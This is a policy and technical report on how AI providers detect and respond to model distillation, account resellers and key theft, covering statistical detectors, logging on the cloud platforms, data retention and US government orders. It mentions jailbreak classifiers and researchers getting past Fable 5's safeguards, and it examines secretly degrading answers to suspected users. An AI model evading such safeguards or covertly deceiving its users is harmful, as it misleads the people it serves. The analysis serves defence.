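The two signals in the last row often have the same innocent cause. A university course might lead hundreds of students to use the same network and ask about the same homework problem on the same evening. Counting the network, the wording and the timing as three separate pieces of evidence would make the students' accounts look as if they had one user. A shared payment card is probably better confirmation, because the students pay for their own accounts.

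Requiring two signals also lets more false accounts through. If each signal independently caught 70 per cent of them, requiring both would catch 49 per cent. A provider may accept that loss when deciding whom to ban, but not when deciding which accounts to examine more closely. Anthropic uses this idea against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. A first test that uses little computing power screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one. Anthropic can accept more false alarms from the first test because that test doesn't refuse anything by itself.

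Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent for its classifiers against distillation, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). These classifiers judge requests, so the figure is not the share of customers whom Anthropic wrongly bans. If the rate were exactly 0.1 per cent and errors were independent, an honest customer who sent 1,000 requests would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. In practice, the errors probably fall on a few customers whose work resembles distillation, but either way one flagged request is a poor reason to close an account.

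### Can the questions alone reveal a campaign?

Several research groups have tested whether a provider can detect distillation, which they call model extraction, from the prompts it receives. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, examined batches of 1,500 prompts instead of judging prompts or accounts one by one. Their software turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares the new batch, X, with a batch of past honest prompts, Y, by calculating

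D = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y),

where k measures how similar two prompts are. If the batches come from the same mixture of subjects, D is close to zero. If prompts resemble others in their own batch more than those in the other batch, D rises. The provider needs only honest traffic to decide how large a value is unusual.

The test flagged every batch containing only extraction prompts and 0.3 per cent of honest batches. It caught 93.7 per cent of batches in which a tenth of the prompts came from the attacker, but only 59 per cent when the share fell to a twentieth. A flag applies to the whole batch, so the provider still has to find out which accounts sent the extraction prompts.

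The method did much worse in Khilar's tests on real conversations with ChatGPT, where ordinary users' interests changed from week to week. Khilar set the method to raise false alarms in 1 per cent of weeks, but it raised them in 11.6 per cent. It caught a simulated campaign of mathematics questions in 60 per cent of weeks. Methods that checked one account at a time caught almost nothing.

Khilar, an independent researcher, designed a detector that looks for accounts whose interests differ from normal traffic in the same way. It summarises what each account asks about, subtracts what was typical of the previous month and compares the accounts in pairs. In a final trial on 17 weeks of data not used in the design, Khilar's detectors caught the simplest campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 per cent. Khilar also published all 184 predictions made before the experiments,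 74 of which failed.

The detectors would probably perform much worse for a real provider than they did in these tests. The simulated campaigns made up between 14 and 50 per cent of the accounts in each test. When their share fell to 2.5 per cent or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable enough to use. In the base-rate example above, false accounts make up only 0.25 per cent, a tenth of that. The data also came from people chatting, not from companies' software, and Khilar had to treat each network address as one account.

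Honest customers who coordinate can also trigger alarms. When a simulated team used three or ten accounts to test a model on a standard set of mathematics questions, one of Khilar's detectors raised an alarm in about four weeks out of five, as often as it did for distillation. The detector can identify a group with an unusual shared interest, but not what the group will do with the answers.

Some campaigns may be impossible to detect from prompts. Suppose an honest group that looks exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in at most a share α of weeks. Khilar shows that no test can then catch the campaign in more than α/π of weeks, because any test that flags the campaign also flags the honest group. If such a group appears in one week in ten and the provider accepts false alarms in one week in a hundred, the provider will catch the campaign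 at most a tenth of the time. The limit may apply to companies that relay their own customers' questions, as Anthropic says Moonshot did, since those questions come from real users. Khilar did not simulate this case.

### What does timing add?

A second study, *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), ignores the content of the prompts and uses only the times when each request arrived and its answer finished. Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 API keys. Each copy sends a request, waits for the answer and then sends the next request, possibly with a different key. The number of busy keys never exceeds eight and hardly changes. It would vary much more if 40 unrelated people held the keys.

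Khilar measures this with the ratio

R = Var(X₁ + X₂ + … + X₄₀) / (Var X₁ + Var X₂ + … + Var X₄₀),

where Xᵢ is the number of requests in progress on key i and Var means variance, a measure of how much a quantity fluctuates. Independent users give a ratio of about 1. Keys that take turns give a lower one, because when one falls idle another becomes busy.

The method works best when the provider already knows some of the accounts. Starting from 20 per cent of a campaign's keys, it could rank the rest within 20 minutes so that a random campaign account placed above a random other account 92 to 100 per cent of the time. This result covered several common ways of sharing keys. Khilar ran part of the test on records from a working AI service and also found two apparent relays there, one with 46 accounts and one with 56.

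A score of 0.95 would be very useful in a small group but much less useful across a whole service. Among 3,000 honest accounts, about 150 would rank above a typical campaign account, and among 10 million, about 500,000 would. A provider would therefore do better to start with a few accounts exposed by payment records or prompts, then look for others with similar timing. Khilar's first study gives some support for starting with known accounts. Its prompt detector recovered 96 to 100 per cent of a campaign from a known 30 per cent, although Khilar gave it the campaign's size and set its thresholds with hindsight.

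Timing can't distinguish a campaign from a legitimate company that spreads its work over several API keys. Khilar included such a company in the tests, and its traffic looked the same as a campaign's.

### What should a provider do with a suspect?

A provider that suspects a group of accounts can slow them down, ask for identification, ban them or alter the answers they receive. These responses differ most in how they affect an honest customer flagged by mistake.

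| Response | Effect on a false account | Effect on an honest customer |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing | Fewer answers each day | Work takes longer |
| Asking for identification | The operator must find a willing person or abandon the account | The customer has to hand over documents |
| Banning | Access ends until the operator opens another account | The customer loses access but knows it and can appeal |
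| Altering answers | The collected data loses value | The customer gets worse answers and may never know |

Slowing an account down is the easiest response to reverse, so a provider can justify it on weaker evidence. Anthropic imposes stricter usage limits on accounts that repeatedly try to extract Claude's reasoning. Since 24 September 2026 it has also charged for some blocked requests, if the false-positive rate for that type of block is below 0.1 per cent. The charges make persistent attempts cost money, but some honest customers also pay for requests blocked by mistake.

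A company could also slow a suspected group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and check whether the group's work moves to other accounts, as Khilar proposed. In simulations, this exposed every campaign that moved its work. But it also flagged honest teams with backup accounts in 82 to 98 per cent of trials, and it took about three months.

Asking for identification lets honest customers show that they are legitimate, but it comes too late to recover what an operator has already taken. Banning accounts is faster. Anthropic says it has closed tens of thousands of accounts it linked to distillation, often within two hours of the start of a campaign, which leaves the operator little time to recover the cost of opening each account.

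Anthropic has also restricted what every customer can obtain, so that it doesn't have to decide which ones are honest. The restrictions mainly protect Claude's written-out reasoning. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a student model trained on one Claude model's full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent on a set of real programming problems in Anthropic's tests, compared with 71.8 per cent for one trained on summaries. API accounts opened since 31 August cannot edit the earlier part of a conversation with some models, which had been one route to the hidden reasoning. Some developers had to rewrite their software as a result.

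Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that distillers now harvest 90 to 99 per cent less data because of the company's new methods. The estimate covers only reasoning taken by distillers whom Anthropic has identified, so it would miss any campaign the company never noticed. Anthropic also acknowledges that no highly sophisticated and persistent opponent has yet tested the full set of defences, and that it doesn't know how long the improvement will last.

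The defences also cost Anthropic money. It says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and that a provider has a financial reason to do nothing because distillers are paying customers. A provider is therefore unlikely to adopt a deliberate policy of careless bans, since each ban loses revenue, but it has less reason to avoid wrongly banning customers who spend very little.

### Should providers secretly give suspects worse answers?

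The joint advisory recommends that companies "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillers. According to CyberInsider, the detailed advice says to do this only when the provider has high confidence, and suggests shallower reasoning or a switch to a less capable model.

A provider may prefer altering its answers to banning an account, because a ban immediately alerts the operator that the account has been found. An operator who doesn't notice the change keeps paying for poor training data, and may discover the damage only after training a model on it. Even suspecting that answers have been altered could force a distiller to spend more on checking them. According to the advisory, the accused companies already run systems that look for such countermeasures.

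Research so far suggests that altering the answers sent to detected accounts may have little benefit. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) tested changing the style of a model's answers to make them worse training material. It found a pronounced effect only when at least 75 per cent of the student model's training answers were altered. At 50 per cent or less, the student did about as well as one trained on normal answers. A provider would therefore have to recognise most of a campaign. Nearly all the accounts flagged by one of Khilar's detectors did belong to the campaign, but it flagged only 12 to 31 per cent of the campaign's accounts.

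*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the harm one well-known defense does to a student model could disappear after further training.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that every false positive would be an ordinary customer receiving worse answers without any way of knowing. With the single test in the base-rate example, that would happen to 99,750 people, some of whom would be using the answers to repair software or understand a medical result. Two independent tests would reduce the number to about 1,000, which is still serious if the answers are wrong and not just less detailed.

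Secret changes to a model's answers could also mislead researchers, as model swapping by resellers can. A team that sends thousands of similar questions to measure a model's safety looks a lot like a distiller. The agencies suggest telling legitimate researchers about the changes, according to The Next Web. But a provider that could reliably identify those researchers would have no reason to alter their answers.

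Researchers have measured the effect on distillers more thoroughly than the effect on wrongly flagged customers, which *Antidistillation is Cheap* leaves to future work. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) warns that distorting a model's answers can lower their quality for ordinary users. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) note that such changes often leave visible flaws, including repetition and broken sentences. In their tests, their method reduced these flaws while preserving the original model's performance, so it would do less harm to someone flagged by mistake.

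A provider that secretly gives a customer a weaker model than the one they paid for is treating them as a dishonest reseller would. It can avoid this by openly refusing the request or saying that a simpler model will answer it, which also lets the customer object. Being open alerts the customer, but that is an acceptable drawback unless the provider has very strong evidence about the account.

### How many bans are mistakes?

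There is little public evidence on wrongful bans. Anthropic has published half-yearly totals for bans, appeals and successful appeals, but these cover violations of every kind, so readers can't tell how often its tests for coordinated accounts catch the wrong people. Complaints from users in China who lost their accounts aren't clear evidence of mistakes either, because those bans were correct under Anthropic's rules if it had identified the users' locations correctly.

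The number of successful appeals is also a poor measure of the number of mistakes. If a provider wrongly bans 1,000 people, 100 of them appeal and 50 succeed, the count misses 950 mistakes. Some people will move to a competitor instead of appealing. Others can't show that they are independent of a group when the provider won't tell them what connected them to it.

A provider could measure its errors more directly by having trained staff check a random sample of flagged accounts before any ban takes effect. If they checked 1,000 accounts and found 40 honest ones, the true share of mistakes among flagged accounts would probably lie between about 3 and 5 per cent. The staff would need evidence beyond the signals that triggered the flag, or they would tend to repeat the software's mistakes. The provider could publish the result without revealing which signals it uses.

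## What do access logs record, and who can read them?

Staff who review a suspicious account depend on logs, the records that computers keep of each action and when it happened. A single request to a model can leave several records, and different companies may hold them.

| Record | What it contains | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Who opened the account's settings, when and from which network address | The provider, or the cloud company for a cloud account |
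| Key use | Which key or program sent the request | The same company, and the customer if it has turned on logging |
| Network | The last machine on the route and the software that sent the request | The same company, and sometimes the customer |
| Model and volume | The model's name and the tokens sent and received | The same company, while the customer sees at least the bill |
| Content | The prompt and the answer | Any of these companies that stores it, and any reseller in between |

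A program that uses an API key doesn't sign in, so if a key leaks, the sign-in records may look normal while a thief runs up charges.

A model's developer may see very little of what customers do with the model on a cloud platform. Microsoft says that OpenAI has no access to the prompts and answers of customers who use OpenAI's models through Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models. If someone split a campaign between Foundry and OpenAI's own API, OpenAI could read only the part sent through its API. Microsoft is the one that monitors Foundry for misuse. With a manager's approval, its authorised employees can read text that its monitoring system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern.

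### What can an investigator learn from a log?

Suppose a firm uses a small model to sort its email, with a key called Mail-1. One night, its log contains these invented entries.

| Time | Key | Network address | Model | Tokens sent | Tokens received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01:58:40 | Mail-1 | A, the firm's server | Small | 640 | 12 |
| 02:10:05 | Mail-1 | B | Largest | 18,200 | 950 |
| 02:10:06 | Mail-1 | B | Largest | 22,750 | 410 |
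| 02:10:06 | Mail-1 | C | Largest | 9,300 | 1,880 |
| 02:11:12 | Mail-1 | A, the firm's server | Small | 710 | 12 |

The log is good evidence that something other than the email program used the key. That program was still working normally from address A, while the requests from B and C had much longer prompts and went to a different model. Theft is a likely explanation, but an employee could also have borrowed the key to try a coding tool on a rented server.

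The investigator can't tell who was at B or C, since either could be a relay. Requests from two addresses in the same second could come from two people or from one program using both. The token counts suggest programming, but summarising long documents would produce similar counts.

Other records would help. If nobody opened the account's settings from an unfamiliar address, the thief probably copied an existing key rather than taking over the account. The prompts might include a file path containing a person's name, but that person could be a reseller's customer who doesn't know the reseller uses a stolen key.

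### What do the cloud platforms record by default?

The firm can do this analysis only if the log exists. On the big cloud platforms, whether it exists often depends on a setting the customer may never have changed.

| Platform | Recorded automatically | Customer must switch on | Default retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock, older endpoint | Administrative changes and ordinary model calls | Prompts and answers | 90 days for the automatic records |
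| Amazon Bedrock, newer endpoint | Administrative actions | Model calls | 90 days for the automatic records |
| Google Cloud | Administrative changes and logins | Model calls, and separately prompts and answers | 400 days for changes and logins, 30 days for model calls |
| Microsoft Foundry | Administrative changes, sign-ins and usage totals | Individual requests | 90 days for changes, 7 or 30 days for sign-ins |

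Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers AI models through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* lists the caller's identity, network address, time and model among the details in each log entry for Bedrock's older endpoint. On the newer endpoint, customers have to turn on logging of model calls and pay for it, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*. A customer that moves its software to the newer endpoint without changing its logging settings therefore stops recording model calls. Security alerts that search for the old service name will also miss calls to the newer endpoint.

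AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* explains that Amazon's optional log of prompts and answers works only on the older endpoint. AWS also keeps an automatic 90-day history, which its *How CloudTrail works* calls immutable. This protects the customer because a thief who has stolen a powerful cloud credential can't alter that history to cover their tracks.

Even when a customer has turned on Google's log of model calls, it may not identify the user. According to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*, requests made with a standard API key all appear under one service account, an identity that belongs to software. If twenty programmers share a key, the log gives the network address of each request but not the programmer's name. The simplified keys for what Google calls express mode produce no such log for the customer. Google's separate log of prompts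 and answers leaves out the caller's identity and network address, so an investigator would have to match it with another log. Google Cloud deletes records of model calls after 30 days unless the customer chooses a different period.

Microsoft automatically collects the number of requests and tokens for each model. These totals can reveal a sudden increase but not which caller caused it. To keep a record of each request, the customer has to configure a diagnostic setting. Even this record omits the text of prompts and answers, according to *Microsoft Foundry Integration*, documentation from Elastic, a company that sells log-analysis software. Microsoft keeps records of administrative changes for 90 days. It keeps sign-in records for seven days for customers on its free tier and 30 days for paying customers.

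These retention periods matter because victims often discover a theft from the bill. Suppose a thief uses a company's key from 1 to 5 June and the company notices on 12 July. On Amazon's older endpoint, the automatic record of the calls still exists. On Google Cloud, the record survives only if the company had switched on logging before the theft and had also extended the retention period. On Microsoft's platform, the sign-in records from early June are gone, and the individual requests survive only if the company had arranged before the theft to save them.

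Without records of the calls made with a stolen key, the company will struggle to show that a stranger ran up the charges. It may also be unable to tell whether the thief used other services that the key could open, so it has to assume the thief did and replace every credential. Recording the calls without their text reveals little private information, and any company that such charges would hurt should do it. Saving every prompt is a harder choice, because an intruder could read the private text in the log.

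### Who is behind the reseller?

Turning on every log would not identify an unauthorised reseller's customers, because the provider's logs attribute their requests to the reseller's accounts. If the reseller rotates accounts, one customer's conversation may also be spread across several of them and mixed with other people's requests.

To identify the person who wrote a prompt, an investigator needs the reseller's log, which the reseller may not have kept or may refuse to hand over. This is harder when resellers sell to other resellers, because a large reseller may know only the smaller one that bought from it. If a request passed through three resellers, and each had a 50% chance of both keeping usable records and sharing them, the investigator would identify the user one time in eight.

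The prompt is then often the best clue, as it was for the state-owned enterprise engineer whose requests Moonshot allegedly relayed. Under zero data retention, the provider doesn't keep the prompt, so this clue is lost.

### What remains under zero data retention?

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts and answers from its API. Approved customers can have the prompts and answers left out. OpenAI still has their account details and usage statistics, so it can see that someone used a key to send a million tokens on Tuesday night, but it can't read them. Even for these customers, it keeps for review any images that its filters flag as possible child sexual abuse material.

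Automatic filters can still check each request as it arrives, but some misuse is visible only across several requests, because each one may look innocent on its own. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and then, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect (Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026)).

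OpenAI warned in April that it might limit access to its permissive cyber models, for example with zero data retention. It said this applied particularly to customers on third-party platforms, where it may know less about the user, the environment or the purpose of a request.

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reported that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Anthropic says the rule also covers customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. In a risk report quoted by Axios, the company predicted that customers would dislike the rule but called it essential for stopping "sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

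Both companies have since designed systems that look for patterns without showing their staff the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which the customer stores its own prompts and answers, and OpenAI's software examines related ones together. OpenAI receives only the type of suspected misuse and its severity. Anthropic's version, which it planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026, also lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage.

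These systems suit a bank that wants to catch a rogue employee, but they are less convincing when the customer is dishonest, such as a shell company that resells access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Anthropic's alerts go to the customer, whose staff must review them. A reseller would ignore them. Anthropic presumably receives some signal too, because Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the company could still police malicious use. OpenAI can act on the signals it receives, but its staff can't check the text unless the customer agrees to share it. OpenAI's announcement also doesn't explain how its software would compare text held by two different customers to find a campaign spread across them.

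### How long should providers keep conversations?

A 30-day retention period is short for investigating a slow campaign. If a provider that deleted all text after 30 days had begun investigating the Alibaba campaign on 10 June, the date of Anthropic's letter, it would have lost all text from before 11 May, which covers the first 19 of the campaign's 45 days. Anthropic keeps text for longer if its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires it, but that doesn't help with requests that looked harmless when they arrived.

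Retention periods for consumer accounts can be much longer. OpenAI normally keeps a ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it, then removes it within 30 days. In 2025, Anthropic began keeping consumers' conversations for up to five years if the user allows training on them, and for 30 days otherwise. Records of an operator's activity may therefore last longer if the operator uses consumer subscriptions rather than the API.

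Keeping a year of conversations instead of a month would expose about twelve times as much text in a breach. Courts can also demand whatever a company holds. In May 2025, a US judge hearing publishers' copyright claims ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had already deleted. The order lasted until September and didn't affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI held no text of theirs to preserve. People tell chatbots about illnesses, marriages and legal trouble, and very few of these users have anything to do with distillation.

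It would be better for a provider to keep text briefly and the times, keys and network addresses for longer. Some methods of linking accounts need only those details, which reveal less than a conversation does. They are still sensitive, since they can show when a person was awake and roughly where they were. The provider could keep an account's text for longer only when it has opened an investigation into that account.

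### Can records trace a leaked dataset or model?

Organisations that host gated files usually have a record of each download but not of what happens to the files afterwards. If 800 accounts downloaded identical files before a leak, the record only narrows the search to those 800. The leaker may not even be one of the account holders, since any of them could have passed the files to a colleague.

Files that differ slightly between recipients are more useful for tracing a copy, as UK Biobank's coded identifiers showed. Fifteen small yes-or-no differences would be enough to tell its 28,582 researchers apart, since they allow 32,768 combinations (2¹⁵). The data holder could, for example, vary the order of some rows or add a few invented records. A model's owner could similarly make tiny changes to the weights in each copy.

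Someone who knows about the marks can try to remove them by sorting the rows or comparing two people's copies. Invented patients could also distort medical research unless approved researchers know how to exclude them, but those researchers are also the people most able to leak the data. At best, a mark identifies an account, and in two of the Xianyu cases, the hospitals said someone other than the account holder had been using it.

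### Why is it hard for companies to share what they know?

Suppose each provider investigates a payment card when more than five accounts use it. An operator could use one card to open five accounts at each of four providers without triggering an investigation. If the providers compared records, they would see twenty accounts on that card.

AI developers already compare some of their records. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators of distillation with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Neither announcement gave the number of accounts exposed by this sharing.

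Privacy law is one obstacle to sharing logs. European law treats email and network addresses as personal data, so a company needs a legal ground to pass them on and should share no more than necessary. Preventing fraud can be such a ground. A company can more easily defend sharing the address of a relay that 500 suspicious accounts used than sharing those accounts' conversations. A provider's own promises may be stricter than the law. Microsoft, for example, has committed not to share its customers' prompts with OpenAI.

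Competition law also limits record sharing between companies, because they are rivals. If they exchanged customers' names, spending and prices, they could use the information to avoid competing. A shared blacklist could also shut an innocent business out of every leading model after one provider's mistake, so each company should investigate a match for itself.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, a US law from 2015, protects companies from some of these claims when they share signs of a cyber threat and remove unrelated personal details. Since 2025, Congress has renewed it only for short periods. The law doesn't count conduct that only breaches a consumer service's terms as a threat, so it applies much more clearly to a stolen API key than to a paying subscriber who trains a model on the answers.

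Companies also want to protect trade secrets. A list of suspect accounts can reveal who a provider's customers are, and a leaked description of how the provider found those accounts could help the people running them.

Cryptography can reduce some of these risks. Private set intersection lets two providers find the entries they have in common without revealing the others. For phone numbers, this is safer than comparing hashes, which are scrambled codes that are always the same for the same number. There are only 10 billion possible ten-digit numbers, so a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second could try them all in ten seconds and recover every number on a hashed list. Private set intersection works well for exact matches, such as a card or phone number, but it is much harder to apply to prompts that are merely similar.

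## What can governments require?

Providers mostly decide for themselves whom to check and what to log, but a government can overrule them. In June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic an order that the company's account records were not enough to carry out.

### The order to exclude foreigners

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a few Glasswing partners. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone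 within hours.

Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Account records can indicate where a customer is, but they provide little evidence of citizenship. Asking for documents would not have solved the problem quickly, because driving licences seldom establish citizenship and a foreign passport doesn't prove that its holder was excluded. The order did not count lawful permanent residents as foreign, so a French engineer with a green card could use Fable but one on a work visa could not.

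Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 200 million of them had taken a document and face check with NIST's maximum error rates, about 22 million honest people would have failed on the first attempt.

Even perfect checks on account holders would have missed many users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, that they might have to control API calls from internal tools and automated agents as well as direct sign-ins. A company could be in breach if its sales program passed a foreign employee's question to Fable. Anthropic would see only the company's API key, so the company would have to check its own staff.

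### How the order ended

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as saying that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report.

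On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that it lifted the controls on 30 June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic reopened Fable worldwide the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked a larger number of harmless programming requests than before.

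Neither step required Anthropic to learn anyone's nationality. It could check the approved organisations against its contracts, and the new filter applied to every user. A provider can use accounts to enforce a list of named organisations within days, but not to enforce a rule based on a fact it never collected. With several months' notice, Anthropic could have asked customers for proof of citizenship or residence, at considerable expense. That wouldn't have addressed the reported problem, since an American could use the same technique.

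### Is an answer from a model an export?

The US Commerce Department used a letter that imposes an export licence requirement on one company without first consulting the public. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is probably not a "release". Users never see the model's weights or code, and Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

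Commerce could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers. The essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes work back from object code to the human-readable source, yet the rules exclude object code from this kind of export. The comparison helps Anthropic's case on the wording of the rules but is weaker on the risk, because providers have reported distillation on an enormous scale.

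Rozenshtein, writing before Bloomberg published the letter, thought the government's legal theory was plausible. An individual answer from a model might count as technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item, such as a tool for cyberattacks. But the letter named the two models rather than particular kinds of answer. It also cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, though the letter excluded all foreigners.

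A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it, and no judge appears to have settled whether an answer from Claude is an export. This also matters for resellers, because if it is not an export, a reseller who forwards it to Beijing has not broken export law by doing so.

### Customers approved by the White House

On the day the government partly relaxed the Mythos order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a "small group of trusted partners". The administration had approved these partners, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI had planned an open release but agreed to the government's request, though it said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

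The restriction was short. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank, a liberal critic of the administration, calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only". A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The denial may be legally correct, but OpenAI received its request two weeks after the government forced a competitor's models offline.

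In August, the administration finished a voluntary framework for reviewing new models and showed it to selected companies. The framework limits which employees can use a model during a 30-day government review and requires detailed logs of who uses it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). These logs are easier to keep than a public service's because few people have access. After the review, "trusted partners" get the model before the public does. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the government would not publish the list of partners or the thresholds that determine which models the framework covers.

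A month later, companies were still trying to find out how to join, as The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wanted the framework published, and noted that most open-source developers had not seen it. GPT-5.6 has long been generally available, but the government still does not appear to have published the framework or the list.

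Secrecy may be reasonable for the thresholds, because an attacker could learn from them what worries the government. It is harder to defend for the criteria that partners must meet, because a hospital that doesn't know them can't prepare an application or show that officials treated it unfairly. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the order and the framework as signs that decisions about access are moving out of open politics.

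### Contract, computer misuse and fraud

In the United States, a provider can sue any customer who breaks its terms for breach of contract. In 2022, a federal judge ruled that hiQ Labs, a data company, had breached LinkedIn's terms in several ways, including through contractors who used false profiles. hiQ later accepted a judgment of $500,000 against it. A provider can win such a case without proving a crime, but it has to find the defendant. A reseller in China may have no assets in the US, and Chinese courts seldom enforce American judgments.

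The main US computer-misuse law, which covers access without authorisation, clearly applies to someone who uses a stolen API key, as in Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139, but less clearly to a paying customer who gives a false name. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that people who are allowed to access information on a computer don't break this law by using that information for a forbidden purpose. An appeals court had earlier decided that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the law, but that continuing to use the site after the owner has explicitly withdrawn permission can. An operator who opens new accounts after a ban is therefore easier to sue or prosecute than one the provider has never caught.

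Fraud law applies when someone lies to obtain money or property, and using a stolen payment card is a clear case. The Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that a lie which induces a deal can be fraud even if the liar intends no financial loss, so an operator who pays full price can still commit fraud. Prosecutors would still have to show that the operator sought money or property, and courts have not yet decided whether a model's answers count as property.

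Feldman and two co-authors argued in November that the US government already has the tools to pursue resellers who supply China. They describe the trade as illegal, but that depends on the reseller. One who uses stolen cards commits a crime, while one who resells a subscription they paid for may only be breaching a contract. No US prosecution of a reseller for supplying Chinese customers appears to be public. Tremblay, in the *William and Mary Law Review*, notes that criminal charges against hackers in China face jurisdictional problems. Charges against resellers who stay there would face the same problems. Prosecutors could more easily reach the shell companies that some resellers set up in the US, and the resellers' account suppliers based in countries that extradite suspects.

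### Sanctions and export lists

Just Security proposes three measures against companies that distil American models, beginning with the Entity List. Sending controlled American goods or technology to a listed company requires a licence. Listing can cut a developer off from chips, but it's unclear whether it stops remote use of a model, for the same reasons that made the Fable order doubtful. It has also failed to prevent distillation so far. Commerce listed a SenseTime company in 2019 and Zhipu in January 2025, and Anthropic accused both of distillation in 2026.

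A new sanctions order could freeze a company's property in the US and forbid Americans to do business with it. This would be a serious threat to Alibaba, which trades around the world, but a much smaller one to a small reseller that takes payment in yuan and can reopen under another name. The US Treasury can also fine companies that serve a sanctioned customer unknowingly. This gives providers a strong reason to check their customers, but a provider deceived by a false account can still be fined. Sanctions law also exempts "informational materials", and a defendant could argue that this exemption covers a model's answers.

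The third measure would bar Americans from investing in listed companies with links to the Chinese military. The ban would make it harder for a developer to raise money but would not close any accounts. SenseTime has been under such a ban since 2021.

All these measures work better against large companies that the government can identify than against the merchants who supply them. They also depend on convincing evidence of who controlled the accounts, especially because China has threatened countermeasures.

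### Proposals in Washington

The US has no general rule requiring AI providers to identify their customers. Several proposals would move towards such a rule or penalise people who bypass existing checks.

| Measure | Main effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identification for cloud services | Cloud companies would have to verify foreign customers | Proposed in January 2024, apparently never finalised |
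| Remote Access Security Act | Export law would cover remote use of controlled technology | Passed by the House in January 2026, apparently not law |
| House bill on model extraction | The government would identify and punish foreign actors who extract American models | Backed by a House committee in April 2026, apparently not law |
| White House memo of 23 April 2026 | Agencies would share information and develop best practices with companies | Issued, but creates no duty for providers |

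The Commerce Department's cloud proposal went furthest on identity. It would have required American cloud companies to collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details and network addresses, verify who the customer was, and find out who owned it, which would help against shell companies. The cloud companies would also have had to make their foreign resellers do the same.

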